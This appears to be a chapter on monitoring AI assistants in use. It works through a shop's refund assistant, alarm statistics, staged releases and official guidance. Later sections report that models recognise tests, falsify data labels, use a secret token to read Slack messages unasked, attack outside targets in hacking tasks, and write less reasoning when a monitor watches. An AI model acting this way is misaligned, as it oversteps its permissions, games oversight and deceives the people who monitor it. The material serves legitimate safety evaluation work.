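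The study is a limited guide to complaints about Claude or ChatGPT. Its votes end in August 2024, its voters chose to compare AI models for free, and rejecting both answers is not the same as reporting a fault. The models on the site also improved so steadily that the researchers couldn't separate the effect of this improvement from that of anything else that grew over the same months. Still, a gradual rise in standards can't easily explain why complaints about Claude jumped on a single day.

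An investigation at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to separate the two explanations. In autumn 2025, more users began to complain about Codex, the company's coding agent, although OpenAI's main product measurements and its staff's own use showed no problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) describes a week in which a dedicated group tested possible causes one by one while engineers sorted more than 100 reports a day. The group found no single large fault that explained a steady decline.

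Investigators looking into complaints about Codex found several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Repeatedly summarising long conversations to save space reduced accuracy, and this was happening in more sessions over time. A bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, or on average less than half a session in a test of 200. Users were also connecting more tools to Codex and building more complicated set-ups. So the complaints had some basis, but much of the apparent decline may have come from changes in how people used the product.

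The investigation also missed a fault. John Zachary Fitch's own account, *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, describes a bug that reached users on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. A security measure changed the settings that Codex passed to the programs it started, which could make those programs fall back on slower methods without an error message. Fitch could reproduce this only in the released version of Codex, and only on computers set up in certain ways. He reported the cause on 8 January 2026, more than three months after the bug shipped.

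Nobody knows how many faults of this kind remain undiscovered. The three main incidents became known because users complained enough that the companies investigated, and the companies then chose to publish what they found. Faults that users notice quickly are therefore likely to be overrepresented among the known cases. Someone watching a coding agent notices when it becomes forgetful, but a customer who gets a slightly worse explanation of a refund has no earlier reply to compare it with and may never report it.

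## Monitoring a system in use

The shop already stores its conversations, so the engineers can grade a sample every day and watch for a rise in failures instead of waiting for that customer to complain. Anthropic recommends this kind of monitoring because it finds problems that invented test cases miss, though customers encounter each problem before the team does.

### From a transcript to a new test case

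The shop should save each transcript with the same version details it records for a test run. Otherwise an engineer who sees failures rise on Tuesday can't tell whether they began with Monday's prompt or with a new version of the order lookup. The record should also list any experiments the customer was part of, since two unrelated experiments helped hide the Claude Code caching bug from Anthropic's engineers.

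To estimate the failure rate, the engineers need a random sample of conversations. They may also want to read suspicious conversations, such as those where the customer gave a thumbs-down or asked for a human, but they should count these separately. If they added 50 complaints to a random sample of 50, the estimated failure rate would jump even though the assistant hadn't changed.

Grading real conversations is harder than grading test cases because nobody has written down the correct final state of the database. The shop can still check whether each refund follows the rules that apply to all refunds, such as where the money may go, and whether the database contains the return that the assistant said it had filed. An LLM judge can grade the explanations, as long as people keep checking some of its verdicts. If a customer later writes again about the same order, or a staff member reverses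 a refund, something probably went wrong, but these signs come too late for a same-day alarm.

Privacy rules may limit who can read the transcripts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, lists this among the main obstacles to monitoring. Removing names isn't always enough, because the time and details of a conversation can identify a person. Some monitoring tools show only summaries of many conversations, which protects customers but hides detail. The shop can instead delete card numbers and addresses but keep the type of payment, which a grader needs to spot a forbidden Mastercard refund.

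When the failure rate rises, somebody has to act on it. A participant in one of NIST's workshops complained that it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring detected an anomaly. At the shop, a named engineer could first read the failed transcripts, then regrade some older ones to check whether the judge has changed, and finally look for a version the failures share.

Once the engineers confirm a failure, they can turn it into a test case. They remove the personal data, rebuild the database as it stood before the conversation and write down the correct result. They should run the new case on the faulty version before they fix anything, because a case that passes there doesn't reproduce the problem.

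### Test cases on the live service

The shop can also run its fixed cases against the live service, using test accounts and dummy orders so that no real money moves. These runs check the content of the replies, which ordinary server statistics don't cover. Leshin and colleagues point out that an endpoint can answer quickly and without errors while its format, tone or use of tools changes.

Fixed cases and real conversations detect different problems:

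| What changes | Fixed cases on the live service | Graded real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The provider alters the model | Detect it if it affects one of the cases, and show which | Detect it if failures rise enough to stand out |
| Customers start asking about subscription renewals | Miss it | Can detect it |
| Customers leave a conversation and return an hour later | Detect a fault only if a case includes the wait | Can detect a fault |
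| Customers ask more difficult questions than before | Stay the same, as they should | Show more failures, even if the assistant is no worse |

The fixed cases have known answers and the same difficulty every day, so a drop in their scores is easier to interpret. If failures rise only in the real conversations, the cause may be a new kind of request, a harder mix of requests or a fault that the fixed cases don't cover.

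### When to raise an alarm

Suppose 5% of conversations normally fail. The share in a daily sample will move around by chance, so the engineers need a limit that it rarely crosses on an ordinary day. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, usually puts the limit three standard errors above the normal rate:

limit = *p* + 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 5% and *n* = 500 graded conversations, the standard error is just under one percentage point and the limit is 7.9%. With 50 conversations the limit is 14.2%. If the true failure rate then rises to 8%, the two charts perform very differently:

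| Graded per day | Failures needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm on a normal day | Chance on a day with an 8% failure rate | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | 0.3% | 52% | 2 days |
| 50 | 8 | 0.3% | 4% | 23 days |

The shop has only about 330 refund conversations a day, so it would have to include other kinds of request to grade 500. On refunds alone, the rise from 5% to 8% means ten more failures a day. By the time the smaller chart raised an alarm, about 230 more customers would typically have had a failed conversation.

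Lowering the limit would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms. If the engineers tested each day's result at the usual 5% level, they would expect about 18 false alarms a year and a 79% chance of at least one in any month, even if nothing changed. People tend to stop investigating after a few false alarms. The three-standard-error limit produces about one a year.

A better use of small samples is to let the evidence build up over several days. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

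*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 3)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of failures among the day's 50 conversations. The engineers subtract 3 because it lies between the 2.5 failures they expect on a normal day and the 4 they expect after the rise. In normal times the total keeps falling back to zero. After the rise it grows by about one a day, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 10. Suppose the daily failures are 4, 5, 3, 6, 2, 5, 4 and 5. The total is then 1, 3, 3, 6, 5, 7, 8 and 10, so the alarm sounds on the eighth day, although no day had more than six failures and the chart's limit is eight.

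With these settings, CUSUM takes about ten days on average to detect the rise, compared with 23 for the daily chart. Each method gives about one false alarm a year. The daily chart is more sensitive to a sudden collapse, so the shop could run both and accept about two false alarms a year.

Leshin and colleagues use another cumulative method, based on e-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when nothing has changed, whatever the earlier results were. If engineers multiply successive e-values together, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 when nothing has changed. They can therefore use 20 as the alarm threshold and check the product every day, or every hour, without raising the overall chance of a false alarm above 5%.

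All these figures assume that conversations fail independently, but a courier strike might bring a hundred difficult requests on one day. The engineers should compare the limits with a few months of ordinary results, and widen the limits if those results cross them too often.

### When the customers change

A failure rate can also rise because customers ask for different things. Suppose the shop compares November with January, when many people return presents bought with gift cards:

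| Type of return | Share in November | Failures in November | Share in January | Failures in January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 3% | 50% | 3% |
| Gift card | 20% | 13% | 50% | 13% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 100% | 8% |

The assistant is exactly as good at each type of return as before. To see this in the total, the engineers can apply November's shares to January's failure rates:

adjusted rate = 0.80 × 3% + 0.20 × 13% = 5%

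If the shares in January had been the same as in November, but the failure rates had been 6% and 16%, the total would still have been 8%. The adjusted rate would also have been 8%, which would suggest that the assistant had become worse.

The shop still has a real problem after the correction, because more customers are getting a bad answer. But the engineers now know to improve gift-card returns rather than look for a change that broke them. The correction doesn't account for requests that become harder within a type, and it can't handle a new type, such as subscription renewals, that has no November share to apply. The labels must also stay consistent. If a language model sorts the requests, a new version of the model could create a shift by itself.

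As a second check, the engineers can replay a fixed sample of old requests through the current system. If November's requests still fail 5% of the time, the January rise probably came from the customers. Replaying a whole conversation is awkward because the real customer was answering the old assistant's replies. The engineers can either test only the next reply at a chosen point or let a simulated customer take over from there. They also have to restore the database to its earlier state.

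Input drift affected OpenAI's measurements of how often its models reason about being graded or monitored. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did this less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation based on OpenAI's own coding tasks. But Astra's rate was higher than the one OpenAI had measured earlier for GPT-5.6. OpenAI attributes the difference to a change in the conversations. Comparing Astra with the earlier figure would wrongly suggest that it reasons about being graded or monitored more often than its predecessor.

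### Releasing a change in stages

Monitoring can also limit the damage from the shop's own changes. In a canary release, a small share of customers gets the new version first. An A/B test randomly splits customers between the versions, often half and half. In a parallel run, the new version receives copies of real requests, but no customer sees its replies. The shop can also release to everyone and wait for feedback.

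The table shows roughly how these methods would perform if a new version raised the failure rate from 5% to 8%. It assumes 330 refund conversations a day and an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level. For feedback, it also assumes that one failure in ten leads to a complaint and that the shop knows its normal number of complaints.

| Method | What the shop needs | Time | Extra failures before detection |
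|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel run | About 800 copied requests | 2 to 3 days | None |
| Canary release to 5% of customers | About 510 graded conversations on the new version | A month | 15 |
| Randomised half-and-half comparison | About 1,060 graded conversations on each version | 6 days | 32 |
| Complaints after a full release | No grading | 2 weeks | 150 |

The canary is slow because it produces only about 17 conversations a day, but it is much better at catching disasters. If the new version failed half the time, the shop would see about eight failures on the first day instead of one, and only a few customers would have suffered. It makes sense to start with a canary for a day or two and then move to a half-and-half comparison, which finds smaller problems.

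The parallel run gives both versions the same requests and harms nobody, which is why it looks best in the table. At three cents a conversation, it would add about $10 a day in model costs. But the new version must not file real refunds, so it needs a copy of the database, and no real customer answers its later replies. The parallel run therefore can't show whether customers understand a new explanation or give up halfway. An A/B test can, though Anthropic warns that such tests often take days or weeks and may not show why a measure changed.

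Complaints are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Under the assumptions above, the rise adds only one complaint a day. People who complain also differ from those who don't, and they tend to report severe problems. Some failures please the customer. If the assistant broke the policy and sent gift-card refunds to people's Mastercards, the shop might get more thumbs-up, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update.

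Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used a method related to the parallel run, simulating the model's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took the service's secret access token from the settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. A grader that checked only whether the notifications stopped would have missed this.

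For mistakes that are hard to undo, all these methods are too slow, so the tool itself should block the action.

### When a model recognises a test

The engineers rely on the assistant behaving with simulated customers as it does with real ones. There is growing evidence that leading models can often tell the difference. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested.

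Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra often recognised when it was being tested. At a very high reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the highest setting. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra recognised the tests so often and Apollo had only three days to run them.

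The trend seems to have continued. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, thinks it is safe to assume that future Astra models will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. That goes further than the evidence, since even GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in only about half of Apollo's samples. But these counts include only what a model writes, and it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

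A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. OpenAI therefore also measures what it calls oversight gaming, in which a model appears to act on its reasoning about being graded in a way that undermines the result. Another language model judges this by reading the reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that this method can't establish cause.

A model that believes it is in a test can also behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions left open whether internet use was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly prohibited it. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed this, the result would be weaker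 evidence about real use. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped their limits.

None of these experiments involved refunds, so they don't show that a customer-service assistant follows its policy more carefully for simulated customers. The shop can look for such an effect by comparing the failure rate for gift-card returns in the suite with the rate in real conversations. A large gap could also mean that the suite's requests are too easy. To find out, the engineers would have to rewrite some cases from real transcripts and see whether the gap closes. In a related comparison, OpenAI found that Astra reasoned about being graded almost equally often in real use and in the simulation based on its coding tasks. This suggests the simulation was realistic, at least for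 the kind of work it copied.

Monitoring real use has weaknesses if the monitor depends on a model's written reasoning. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could lead it to write much less, and it occasionally escaped detection. OpenAI therefore also monitors the released model's actions. Actions alone often reveal serious damage, but they don't always show whether the model made an honest mistake or underperformed deliberately. For most refunds this distinction doesn't matter, because the shop needs to know where the money went, and the database records that regardless of what the model wrote.

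### Official guidance

The report by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026, documents problems with monitoring and sets no requirements. The agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. The report sorts monitoring into six categories, each with a question:

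| Category | NIST's question, in brief | A possible check at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Refunds go to the right place |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Replies arrive on time |
| Human factors | Is it transparent and of high quality? | Customers understand why a request failed |
| Security | Is it safe from attacks and misuse? | Nobody can talk the assistant into a false refund |
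| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Refunds meet consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Little that one shop could measure |

A team that tracks only failed refunds would mostly cover the first category. Human factors made up a larger share of the topics raised in the workshops than of those in the papers, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected this area.

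The report doesn't recommend a sample size, alarm limit or schedule. Participants repeatedly asked for standards, and one said that it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how". This is difficult partly because refund assistants, coding agents and medical tools each need their own measures, and partly because nobody sees the whole system. The model's developer may not know how a shop uses the model unless the shop tells it, and the shop can't see what the developer changes. Privacy promises to business customers can also prevent useful logs from being shared.

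Rao and colleagues refer US federal agencies to memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office for requirements on continuous monitoring. The memorandum is addressed to agencies, so it doesn't bind private companies.

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to follow a written monitoring plan, and to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses such a system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and report risks. These duties depend on the Act's rules for high-risk systems taking effect, and they cover listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. An ordinary refund assistant isn't on the list, so the shop would have to decide for itself how much monitoring its customers need.
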